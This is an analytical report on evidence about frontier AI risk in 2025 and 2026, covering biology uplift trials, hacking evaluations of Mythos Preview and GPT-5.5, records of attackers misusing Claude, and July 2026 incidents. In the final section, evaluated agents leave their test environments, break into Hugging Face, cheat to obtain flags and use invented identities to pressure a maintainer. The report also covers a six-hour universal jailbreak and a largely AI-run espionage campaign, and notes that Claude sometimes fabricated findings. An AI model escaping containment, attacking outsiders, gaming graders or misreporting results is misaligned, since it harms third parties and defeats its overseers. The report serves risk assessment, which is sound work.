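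On the Virology Capabilities Test, where o3 had beaten 94% of experts, novices with models scored 28%, compared with 22% for experts and 5% for novices with only the internet. On Humanity's Last Exam, novices with models scored 28%, while the best model alone scored 21%. A model's score is therefore not a reliable upper limit on what its users can do.

Models gave novices no advantage on a long virology design task. Novices scored 58% without them and 53% with them. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because everyone had received the key published paper, which left little for a model to find. If their explanation is right, uplift depends heavily on what the comparison group already has, just as marginal risk depends on the baseline. Some refusals and a missing part of the instructions also affected the task.

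Participants with access to models used versions with safeguards, and 90% of them gave no sign of trouble getting past those safeguards. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the safeguards barely hindered misuse. That conclusion seems too strong, because an absence of complaints is indirect evidence and a multiple-choice question is much less likely to trigger a filter than an open request for help with a weapon.

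### Why people gained less in the laboratory

The trial was too small for such a difficult sequence of tasks. Its designers had assumed success rates of 19% without models and 40% with them. At the internet-only group's actual success rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The laboratory trial had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, however, and a higher chance of detecting a fourfold gain like the one in the computer study. The upper end of the laboratory interval, 2.62, is just below the lower end of the computer interval, 2.63. One interval is for a ratio of rates and the other for a ratio of odds, but the two ratios are nearly the same when only about 6% succeed. Low statistical power probably hides some uplift, but it is unlikely to explain the whole difference between the studies.

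Another explanation is that experts write the tests, and the tests suit expert users. Hong and colleagues point out that a trained biologist can spot a wrong answer and ask a precise follow-up question, whereas a novice may be able to do neither. Novices in the computer study did gain a great deal on expert-written tests, but they could pass an expert's question to a model word for word. Novices in the laboratory had to work out for themselves what to ask, often without knowing what had gone wrong.

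Both studies suggest that novices didn't get all the information the models could provide. In the laboratory study, 40% of the novices with access to models never uploaded an image, although a photograph is an obvious way to show a model a failing experiment. In the computer-based study, novices often scored lower than the models did alone, and those who deferred more to the models tended to do better. Deference works well when the model is usually right, but it is much riskier in a laboratory when the model is wrong, because the novice may lose days before finding out.

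Hands-on skill is the first explanation people usually give, and some evidence supports it. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which makes sense if watching a procedure teaches more than reading about it. Participants with models lost some confidence in them between the second and eighth weeks, while those without became more convinced that a model would have helped.

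But the results for individual tasks don't fit this explanation very well. Experts had expected novices to find cell culture difficult because it requires practised manual and visual skill, yet 55% succeeded with only the internet, and models seemed to help most with this task. Models gave no visible advantage in the DNA task, even though choosing materials on a screen was an important part of the work.

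Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations to see where that task had gone wrong. Of the 60 people with models who requested materials, 27 used the wrong materials in their last attempt and another four used the wrong method, which left 29 with a plan that could have worked. The original analysis had counted 56 of the 60 as requesting the right materials. Because only 12 finished the task, most had appeared to fail while carrying out the lab work.

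Twelve successes out of 29 is 41%, about twice the rate among the 56. This probably somewhat overestimates novices' hands-on ability, since people who got the plan right may also have been more careful at the bench. Even so, much of what looked like a lack of practical skill was poor planning, and the models had often given incorrect advice.

The trial is less reassuring than its headline result. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) warns biosecurity professionals against relying on laboratory inexperience to prevent misuse because, it argues, the simplest route to harm needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial doesn't settle whether inexperience would prevent misuse. A real project would be harder in some ways, because the trial's tasks were separate and partly simplified, and participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory.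 But a real project could also last longer than eight weeks, and the person wouldn't have to stop work after four hours a day.

### What this says about the models of late 2026

The internet-only result should remain useful for some time, because it doesn't depend on which models exist. Before the trial, experts disagreed widely about what novices could do unaided, and according to METR's post, this baseline is one of the trial's main contributions.

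The uplift estimate goes out of date much faster. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that they handle badly written questions better. Both improvements help novices in particular, so a repeat of the trial would probably find more uplift. The 2025 result therefore can't support an inability argument for a late-2026 model.

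Newer written tests still don't measure how well people do laboratory work with a model's help. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many benchmark tasks no longer distinguish between models. Recent gains were concentrated in the difficult tasks, which are also the ones thought to bear on real risks. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* describes 100 tasks based on raw experimental data, including the ambiguous images and failed experiments that tidier tests leave out. These tasks are closer to laboratory work, but they still test an AI system rather than a person using one.

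SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers versions of the model with and without safeguards. The model was highly capable in biology but showed no distinct jump over its predecessors. SecureBio had 18 days between getting access and delivering its final report, and OpenAI released the model four days later. Active Site's trial took eight weeks in the laboratory and more than a year of work by a team of four, and cost $1.9 million. Righetti proposes running such trials about twice a year, separately from individual releases, and using them to check how informative the quicker tests are. That would work only where a company can still tighten safeguards after a release.

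No comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models appears to have published results by early December 2026, though Active Site has said it intends to repeat its own. After seeing the first result, the forecasters whom Parry and colleagues surveyed expected only 7% of people with models to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat. That now looks low because so many of the original failures involved mistakes that newer models avoid. If 25% of people with models and 5% of those without completed the tasks in a repeat, the median forecaster would put the chance of a large outbreak at 0.7%, compared with 0.3% if there were still no large uplift.

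Even repeating the trial would provide little evidence about trained biologists, who are better able to recognise a wrong answer and put a correct one into practice. Trials with them are harder to run because teams of experts are difficult to recruit and there is no agreed standard of success for an original project.

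## Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5: two release decisions in spring 2026

Hacking tests can produce results before a model's release, whereas laboratory trials take months. In April 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had such results for similar models and made different release decisions. On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected partners, largely because of its hacking ability. On 23 April, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public with safeguards, although it scored close to Mythos Preview on several tests.

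### Anthropic's decision

By April most of Anthropic's standard hacking tests had become too easy to be useful. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Anthropic ran 35 tasks from Cybench, a public set of capture-the-flag hacking challenges, and Mythos Preview solved each one on all ten attempts. Anthropic therefore gave more weight to tasks involving real software.

One test used an old version of the Firefox browser whose flaws Mozilla had since fixed. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 50 groups of crashes and asked it to turn one into a working exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a flaw. The previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had managed this twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did it very reliably over 250 trials. Nearly all of its successes relied on the same two flaws, but it still beat the earlier models when Anthropic removed them. The test also left out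 some of the browser's protections. The results are good evidence of a jump over Opus 4.6, but weaker evidence about attacks on a browser as people run it.

Anthropic also used the model to look for flaws in current software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports thousands of serious flaws that developers hadn't known about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years.

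These findings led Anthropic to withhold the model from general release, although its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing severe risks, did not require it to.

Anthropic gave partners access to the model through Project Glasswing. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also extended access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and committed up to $100 million in usage credits. Partners could use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic monitored their use but did not block exchanges that its classifiers flagged, because defenders often need to do things that look like attacks. The deployed configuration was therefore fairly close to unrestricted conditions, and the main safeguard was control over who had access.

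On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it wrote that partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, and that a general release would need safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built. By October it was offering its strongest models to vetted security professionals through three tiers of access.

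### OpenAI's decision

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability thresholds for hacking, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as High, which calls for safeguards, but below Critical. A Critical model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

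To rule out the Critical level, OpenAI had GPT-5.5 search for flaws in widely used, well-protected software, including browsers. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes campaigns that lasted several days, with large computing budgets and many parallel lines of investigation. The model found credible leads and partly developed some of them, but never produced a complete working exploit on its own. OpenAI thought the main obstacle was judgement, such as knowing which leads deserved more work.

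This inability argument is better than most because OpenAI pushed the model hard, but it covers only what the model can do alone. A skilled human could add judgement about leads, so a model can fall short of Critical and still help an expert attacker. Irregular, which also tested GPT-5.5, concluded that the model gave significant uplift to novice and moderately skilled operators and could assist even highly skilled ones.

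On OpenAI's own cyber ranges, GPT-5.5 passed 14 of 15 scenarios, up from 11 for GPT-5.4. A pass required only one success in 16 attempts. A model with a 10% chance of success on each independent attempt would pass a scenario about 81% of the time, so these results are much better evidence of what the model can do than of how reliably it can do it.

Since GPT-5.5 had High capability, OpenAI also needed its safeguards to work. It trained the model to refuse clearly harmful requests, ran a monitor that could block dangerous answers, and restricted or banned suspicious accounts. Verified defenders could apply for a version with fewer restrictions through the Trusted Access for Cyber programme.

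AISI tested these safeguards before launch. Its experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, a single method that got prohibited answers to every malicious hacking query OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem in the version it gave AISI prevented AISI from checking the final setup, including whether it blocked this jailbreak. OpenAI reports that the final setup blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak from separate outside testing campaigns, which provides some reassurance.

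### How close the two models were

AISI tested both models on the same tasks, which gives the clearest comparison. Its range The Last Ones has 32 steps grouped into nine milestones. McFadyen and colleagues describe it as ending with the theft of sensitive data from a protected internal database. The percentages in brackets are 95% confidence intervals for the success rate.

| AISI test | Mythos Preview, first version tested | Mythos Preview, newer version | GPT-5.5 |
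|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-level CTFs | 73% | Not reported | 71% |
| The Last Ones, complete runs | 3 of 10 (7–65%) | 6 of 10 (26–88%) | 3 of 10 (7–65%) |
| Cooling Tower, complete runs | None | 3 of 10 (7–65%) | None |

The CTF scores are too uncertain to rank the models. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview, the latter lower than the 73% AISI first published. OpenAI's system card gives AISI's pre-launch figure for GPT-5.5 as 66.7%, plus or minus 15.9 points, so any of these differences could be due to chance.

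Reports also differ on how often GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones. OpenAI's system card gives one run in ten, while Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) and Digital Watch give two. The table uses three, the figure AISI itself published in May. The choice makes little difference, because even one success in ten runs is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 45%.

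AISI ran its first tests on an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. Partners had a stronger checkpoint, according to *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The first published range results therefore understated the capabilities of the model that partners were using.

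The improvement from three complete runs to six is weak evidence by itself, because a gap at least that large would appear more than a third of the time if the two checkpoints were equally good. The newer checkpoint also solved Cooling Tower, which no model had done before, and that makes a real improvement more likely.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which measure exploit development, into one index. It found that the version of Mythos Preview given to partners was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. Epoch AI argues that the models had looked equal partly because people compared GPT-5.5 with the early Mythos Preview checkpoint, and partly because both models scored near the maximum on older benchmarks, though their scores differed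 on newer, harder ones.

Anthropic had estimated that another company would take six to eighteen months to release a model with similar hacking ability. GPT-5.5 came out 16 days after the Mythos announcement and roughly matched the early Mythos checkpoint. Epoch AI's central estimates place GPT-5.5 about four months of ordinary progress behind the later checkpoint. Anthropic's estimate looks too long by either comparison, although Epoch AI's intervals are wide enough that the gap could be larger.

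The gap may also be smaller at a fixed price than at a fixed token budget. XBOW, which tests its clients' security by attacking their systems, found Mythos Preview unusually precise for the number of tokens it used. But The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports XBOW's finding that GPT-5.5, given more time, often did as well or better at a lower cost.

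### How far the range results reach

AISI's cyber ranges had no active defenders, defensive tools or penalties for setting off alarms, so AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access to them.

Defenders can greatly reduce an attacker's success. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) reports that AI attackers on other simulated networks succeeded 41–100% of the time without defenders and 0–55% of the time against AI defenders. In one scenario with 15 machines, a defender running on Opus 4.6 kept the attacker out of all of them. In another, it only slowed the attacker and reduced the number of machines lost by 45%. These figures can't be used to correct AISI's scores because the networks were different. But they suggest that a model could do much worse against a company with a competent security team than its score on an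 undefended range implies, with a much smaller drop against a company without one.

Anthropic's system card also reports that, in a difficult test by an outside evaluator, the early checkpoint found no new way out of a properly configured and fully updated sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain a program. This failure got less attention, but it fits AISI's conclusion fairly well, since the model was strongest against neglected systems.

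### What the model found in real software

Finding a flaw and exploiting it are separate skills, and an attacker needs both. Epoch AI considers Mythos Preview a clear advance in exploiting flaws but is much less sure that it is an advance in finding them.

The most striking evidence on discovery comes from 21 notable organisations, where recorded high- and critical-severity flaws rose to 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. The rise coincided with both the release of Mythos Preview and a surge in spending on this kind of search, including Anthropic's credits and a similar programme from OpenAI. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with a similar search budget. To isolate the model's contribution, researchers would need to run old and new models on the same code with the same budget.

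The sceptics' favourite example is curl, a data-transfer tool built into very many products. Security researchers had already scanned its code repeatedly with other AI tools, and Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, called the excitement about the model "primarily marketing" and saw no evidence that it found more advanced problems than earlier tools. But in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), he also praised the report's explanations of about twenty ordinary bugs and its very low number of false alarms. Having few false alarms is valuable because maintainers lose a lot of time checking reports that turn out to be wrong.

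Epoch AI took the result as a sign that earlier AI tools had already found whatever Mythos Preview could have found in curl. Later discoveries make the scan look less informative. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reports that a community effort after the Mythos scan found 18 more vulnerabilities, which curl's developers fixed in a single release. One was 25 years old, so it was certainly in the code when Mythos Preview examined it. In *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*, Stenberg announced another 22 in early October, including the first since 2023 that the project rated as high severity.

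Curl clearly had more flaws in May than the scan found. Mythos Preview may have been unable to find them, or the scan may not have drawn out its full ability. A third party ran the scan, not Stenberg, according to heise online's *Mythos finds a security vulnerability in curl*. Like any failed test, one scan is weak evidence of the model's limit. The curl case is evidence against claims that Mythos Preview will reliably find every flaw, but not against Epoch AI's finding about exploits, which the scan did not measure.

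### Whether the lack of a catastrophe shows that the tests exaggerated

Some sceptics argued that the test results must have overstated the danger, because GPT-5.5 was about as good at hacking as Mythos Preview and no catastrophe followed its public release. Reuters' *Analysis-Fears of unfettered hacking spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI model overstated* (2026) reported on 20 May that security practitioners were also calling the early fears overblown.

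AISI's results implied that a model could break into small, badly defended networks. If criminals had used GPT-5.5 that way, the likely result would have been more break-ins at small businesses, not the catastrophe that the argument assumes the tests predicted. Anthropic did warn of severe consequences if such abilities spread without adequate safeguards. Mythos Preview provides no test of that warning, because Anthropic never offered the model to the public.

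The GPT-5.5 that AISI used to attack its ranges also differed from the public version. OpenAI had reduced its refusals for the capability tests, while ordinary users faced the refusals, the monitor and the threat of losing their accounts. If those safeguards worked, even a very dangerous underlying model would probably have caused little harm that spring.

This reply has a weakness, however, because AISI needed only six hours to defeat an earlier version of the safeguards, and skilled criminals might have managed something similar with the final one. The weaker the safeguards were, the more the apparent absence of disaster that spring supports the sceptics, because more people could have used the full ability. Anyone who says both that the safeguards were useless and that the absence of harm means nothing needs another explanation for it.

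Time supplies part of one. Only 49 days passed between the release of GPT-5.5 and Epoch AI's review of 11 June. Suppose the release had created a risk of catastrophes that strike at random, once a year on average. The chance of seeing none in that time would be

e^(−49/365) ≈ 0.87

Someone who started with even odds between that rate and no risk should have lowered their probability of that rate only from 50% to about 47%. If the expected rate was one catastrophe a month, the chance of seeing none falls to about 20%, and someone with the same even odds should have dropped to about 17%. The quiet weeks were therefore strong evidence against predictions of immediate disaster, but very weak evidence against a serious risk over the following years. Attackers also need time to learn what a new model can do and build tools around it, which makes the first weeks even less informative.

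Smaller harms could have gone unnoticed. Victims often keep break-ins quiet, and an investigator who finds one may be unable to tell whether a model helped. Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI cybersecurity official, told Reuters that ransomware attacks were already taking less than an hour and that most threats did not rely on AI. With so much ordinary crime, even a sizable increase from one model would be hard to detect. Defenders were also fixing flaws at an unusually high rate that spring, which may have prevented some attacks, though nobody has measured how many.

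Practitioners had a better argument for low added risk than the absence of a catastrophe. One researcher with early access to Mythos Preview told Reuters that for months, if not years, AI had been finding more bugs than people could handle, and that the hard part was checking and fixing them. If comparable tools were already available, one more model could add little risk even if its capability score was high and accurate.

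But the same researcher said that Mythos Preview needed less detailed instructions than earlier models, so less skilled people could get good results from it. The practitioners were talking mostly about finding flaws, while the largest measured improvement was in exploiting them. A backlog of known but unfixed flaws is a much bigger problem for defenders when a model can easily write exploits than when exploits are hard to write. Epoch AI expects that wide access to Mythos-level ability would force defenders to fix flaws much faster to avoid a large increase in successful attacks.

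The two releases are a poor test of how well capability evaluations predict deployed risk. The models were not equally capable, Claude Mythos Preview, the more capable one, was never released to the public, and GPT-5.5 was released with safeguards whose strength outsiders couldn't fully check. Seven weeks without reported harm from the models could reflect weak models, strong safeguards, slow attackers or harm that nobody traced to a model. Developers' records of misuse can distinguish between some of these explanations, because they show what attackers tried to do with a released model and how far they got.

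## What attackers did with released Claude models, 2025–2026

Anthropic regularly publishes records of how people misuse its Claude models. The attackers in these records chose their own targets and used the public product with its safeguards on. Their requests and results can therefore serve as a check on what the hacking tests seemed to predict.

### A year of banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic's automated safeguards and investigators found the accounts. The company banned others in the same period, but it chose these because it knew enough about their activity to match it to MITRE ATT&CK, a public database of attackers' methods.

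Each account received a risk score from 0 to 100. The score adds up how threatening the person seemed, how much the model contributed to the harm they asked for, and how much damage they did or could have done. The share of accounts that scored medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second.

Conventional risk formulas multiply their factors, so the risk is zero if any factor is zero. Under such a formula, someone who had built working malware with Claude but had no known victim would score zero. Anthropic summed the factors instead so that its investigators would notice such people. The drawback is that the scores are, as Guru and colleagues write, "not predictions of whether an attack will be successful". The rise from 33% to 56% means that a larger share of the people Anthropic caught had worrying scores. It doesn't measure how much harm they did or whether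 harm increased.

Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. If Anthropic had simply become better at catching everyone, the share would have stayed the same, so the improvement must have favoured riskier accounts. How large would it have to be to explain the whole rise? The unrounded shares are 33.5% and 56.1%, and the ratio of riskier accounts to low-risk ones grew by a factor of

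(0.561 / 0.439) ÷ (0.335 / 0.665) ≈ 1.28 ÷ 0.50 ≈ 2.5

If the true mix of attackers never changed, Anthropic would have had to become about two and a half times better at finding and documenting risky accounts, relative to other accounts. That is a large improvement, but some of it probably happened. Early in the second half of the study, Anthropic discovered an espionage campaign that ran largely on Claude and responded by improving its detection of that kind of attack.

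### What they asked for, and what cyber ranges test

Most of these people wanted help preparing for an attack. According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), 560 of the 832 accounts (67.3%) used Claude to write malware. Only 54 (6.5%) used it to move through a network they had already entered.

Much of what a cyber range tests is moving through a network, which few of the banned users wanted a model's help with. The most common request in the record was for help avoiding detection, which came from 84.4% of the accounts. AISI's ranges reveal little about how well models can provide that help, because they didn't penalize models for triggering alerts.

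Still, few people may have used Claude inside a network because it wasn't yet good enough at that work, in which case rising range scores would be a useful early warning. The study found small signs of a shift toward such use. Between its two halves, the use of Claude to find accounts inside a network that the attacker had already entered rose by 8.9%, while its use for phishing fell by 8.6%. But the low use inside networks could also mean that Claude refused, that attackers preferred their usual tools, or that most of them never got into a network. The record doesn't show which explanation is right.

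The 54 accounts that did use Claude in this way had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. Guru and colleagues found no better marker of a high-risk actor. But some of the difference may come from how the score is calculated, because they list movement through a network among its most heavily weighted activities.

An attacker's technical skill was a weak predictor of risk. Because skill is part of the risk score, Guru and colleagues removed it and measured its correlation with the rest of the score. The correlation was 0.28, so differences in skill account for only about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score. The number of different techniques an account used was no better a predictor, with a correlation of 0.27. The least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average, and the most skilled used about 20.

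If a test shows that an expert can do something dangerous with a model, the developer can't safely assume that only experts will manage it. Novices in the biology trial gained much less from models, perhaps because they had to do the laboratory work themselves, whereas a hacker can have the model do the work. But skill probably matters more among would-be attackers in general than among these 832, because a beginner who asked a few vague questions and gave up would have left too little detail to be included in the study.

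### The espionage campaign

The campaign that Anthropic discovered in mid-September 2025 is the best-documented case of a model carrying out most of a real attack. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It spent ten days investigating the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it found them, and published its findings in November.

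Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80–90% of the tactical work on its own. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as the move from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. If every four hours of Claude's work needs ten minutes of a person's, one person could in principle supervise 24 operations at once.

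The real number was probably lower, because Claude often overstated its findings and occasionally made things up, such as login details that didn't work. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Someone looking only at test scores might not have expected even this much. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from about the same time, reached AISI's 80% success rate only on hacking tasks of about 16 minutes. But a spy agency can manage with a lower success rate, because it can try thirty organisations, settle for a few, and pay people to catch the model's mistakes. So a model that scores badly on a demanding test of reliability may already be useful to a patient attacker.

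These attackers used Claude in its deployed configuration, so the case is also evidence about its safeguards. Refusal training didn't stop the campaign from starting, and monitoring caught it only after some organisations had lost data.

Guru and colleagues gave this group the maximum score of 100, which they attributed to the scaffolding the group built around Claude. The group used 30 techniques, more than the median of 16, but dozens of medium-risk accounts used a similar number and several low-risk accounts used more.

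A count of techniques shows which kinds of action took place, but not whether a person or the model connected them. One person might ask Claude for thirty pieces of code over several months and run each by hand. Another might build software that lets Claude perform thirty kinds of action itself and choose each step based on earlier results. Both would have the same count, but the second person could attack many organisations at once with very little labour. The espionage group had built software of the second kind, largely from ordinary security tools that anyone can get.

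Like the count, capture-the-flag challenges don't measure what made this group dangerous. Cyber ranges come closer to measuring it, especially when the testers' scaffolding is as good as the attackers'.

One case is weak evidence for a general rule, though, and the score reflects the attacker's threat profile and the damage done as well as the effect of the scaffolding. A state-backed group that broke into government agencies would score high on threat profile and damage no matter how it had used Claude.

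### Reports from later in 2026

Later cases make the explanation more convincing. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. By then, every class of attacker it investigated, from state agencies to people working alone, was organising models in this way, and some used publicly available agent software. One activist working alone kept a list of 42 target organisations and got into at least 14. Anthropic warns that it selected the most notable and novel cases, so they can't be used to estimate how often such attacks succeed.

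A model's autonomy did not determine how severe an attack was. Anthropic treats autonomy and severity as separate, and in several of the most serious break-ins a person directed every step. An argument that a model cannot do something alone, like OpenAI's for GPT-5.5, does not cover attacks that a person directs.

None of the operations relied on a wholly new method. Anthropic thinks AI mainly made familiar attacks cheaper, and so made more organisations worth attacking. OpenAI had reached a similar view earlier, writing in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) that attackers "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster" and were not gaining new offensive abilities from its models. If both companies are right, Irregular's measure of cost per success is closer to what changes an attacker's behaviour than a test of whether a model can find something no human would.

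Some of Google's evidence has the advantage of starting from the victims. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on work by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, as well as on misuse of Google's Gemini models. It describes attackers moving from early experiments with AI to using it on an industrial scale. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports that by September Google had found a case in which attackers used AI agents to break into a cloud system and then plan, build and carry out a mass theft of login details, all in under six hours.

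Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in November that attackers were increasingly using groups of autonomous agents. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that one such system exploited software flaws without human input. Fixes for those flaws already existed, so the system threatened organisations that had not installed them. This fits AISI's conclusion from its ranges that models were most clearly a danger to weakly defended networks.

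These later reports support the claim that capable models make such attacks possible, but they give much less support to the idea that the model with the best test score will cause the most harm. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its newer Fable and Mythos models. All the hacking in its September report involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, even though Mythos Preview had clearly beaten Opus 4.6 on AISI's range. Attackers did want the stronger models. One criminal tried more than a dozen ways to reach a Claude model that Anthropic hadn't yet released, and failed every time. Access and safeguards probably explain most of the difference, although Anthropic may also have missed some misuse.

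### What a record of bans leaves out

Anthropic's account study covers only people Anthropic caught. The most careful attackers and people who used someone else's access are the most likely to be missing. The activist with 42 targets worked for a month using only access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, so the activity looked like the customers' own. Anthropic also chose the accounts, designed the score and applied it, and nobody outside the company can repeat the study without the underlying conversations.

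Even a complete list of banned accounts would be a poor measure of harm, because Anthropic sees what a person asks Claude to do but often not what happens afterwards at the target. It can't always tell whether someone used a piece of malware, or whether an attack would have succeeded without Claude. To estimate marginal risk, researchers would need data on comparable attacks by people who didn't use Claude.

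Attackers may also use several companies' models for one operation, as OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) pointed out in February, so each company sees only part of what happened. Some of the people who asked Claude for malware may have used another model once they were inside a network. If so, the 6.5% figure would underestimate the share of attackers who use AI at that stage.

Some harm involving AI would not appear in a study of attackers' accounts. In October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack* (Roberts, 2026) attributes the theft to North Koreans and calls it the biggest hack in crypto history. Binance says the thieves used one of its own internal AI tools, according to *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (Cabral, 2026).

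The largest gap in the record is misuse of open-weight models. Someone who runs one on their own computer has no account to ban, and no developer sees what they ask. If recorded misuse of Claude fell next year, attackers might have given up or switched to models that nobody monitors.

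## The 2026 incidents in which tested models attacked real systems

In July 2026, models attacked real organisations during tests of their hacking ability, without anyone asking them to. In the misuse cases, by contrast, people wanted the attacks to happen. OpenAI and AISI have each published a detailed account of one of the July incidents.

### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks in which a model must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a flag. To estimate the most its models could do, OpenAI had reduced their refusals and left off the classifiers that block dangerous requests in its products. The models had no direct internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of what followed was the work of a research model that was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol and never intended for release.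 GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for a smaller part.

Agents that were stuck on their tasks got out of the test environment and looked for answers. They guessed that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, might have the answers, and broke into its systems between 11 and 13 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also obtained login details and a limited amount of internal data. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

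Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and announced its involvement on 21 July. Hugging Face's earlier disclosure is evidence against the incident being a publicity stunt. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that some commentators wondered whether incidents of this kind were.

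OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. After a second alert on 5 July, OpenAI took the affected system offline, repaired it and restarted the hacking tests on 7 July. The break-in at Hugging Face began four days later.

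Once it understood what had happened, OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym runs, then deactivated and encrypted the research model. It also paused certain frontier training for two weeks, a step it announced in August, and held back some larger runs for longer. It restarted the largest on 28 August.

### The AI Security Institute's incident

Between 25 and 28 July, AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times on two cyber ranges. It had disabled the developers' cyber classifiers and deliberately given the agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

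In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It used several invented identities to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. It also sent messages and files to real people to persuade them to run harmful code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but said that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance.

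On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system. Within about an hour they had ended the runs and isolated the machines, and AISI also cut off internal access to its most capable models. General network monitoring detected the activity after it had happened, because AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the agents as they worked. AISI then paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations for about two months.

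Mythos 5 acted out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35 (3%). These percentages are poor estimates of how often either model would do so again, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public offers to collaborate and reusable accounts, which later agents found. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules. But AISI saw the same behaviour in some runs with correct instructions, so the faulty prompt doesn't fully explain it.

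Other testers had similar problems, involving more than one company's models and more than one test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during hacking evaluations. The company later raised the count to four. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second outside tester disclosed cases on the same day as AISI.

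### What the hacking scores left out

The break-in at Hugging Face is good evidence that the abilities measured in tests carry over to real networks. The agents got in even though Hugging Face had a security team, whereas AISI's ranges had no active defenders. OpenAI (2026) concluded that these "theoretical capabilities do apply in real-world settings". However, the agents had unusual advantages. They shared discoveries across separate runs, and some had far larger reasoning budgets than OpenAI's products allow.

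ExploitGym was designed to measure ability, and its scores did not indicate the models' propensity to attack outsiders. According to OpenAI, the break-in didn't improve the scores. Most agents had already obtained the right flag by cheating, but they kept attacking for days because they wrongly believed that the grader would also check how they had found it. OpenAI learned about the attack from security alerts, and about the agents' motives from their recorded reasoning.

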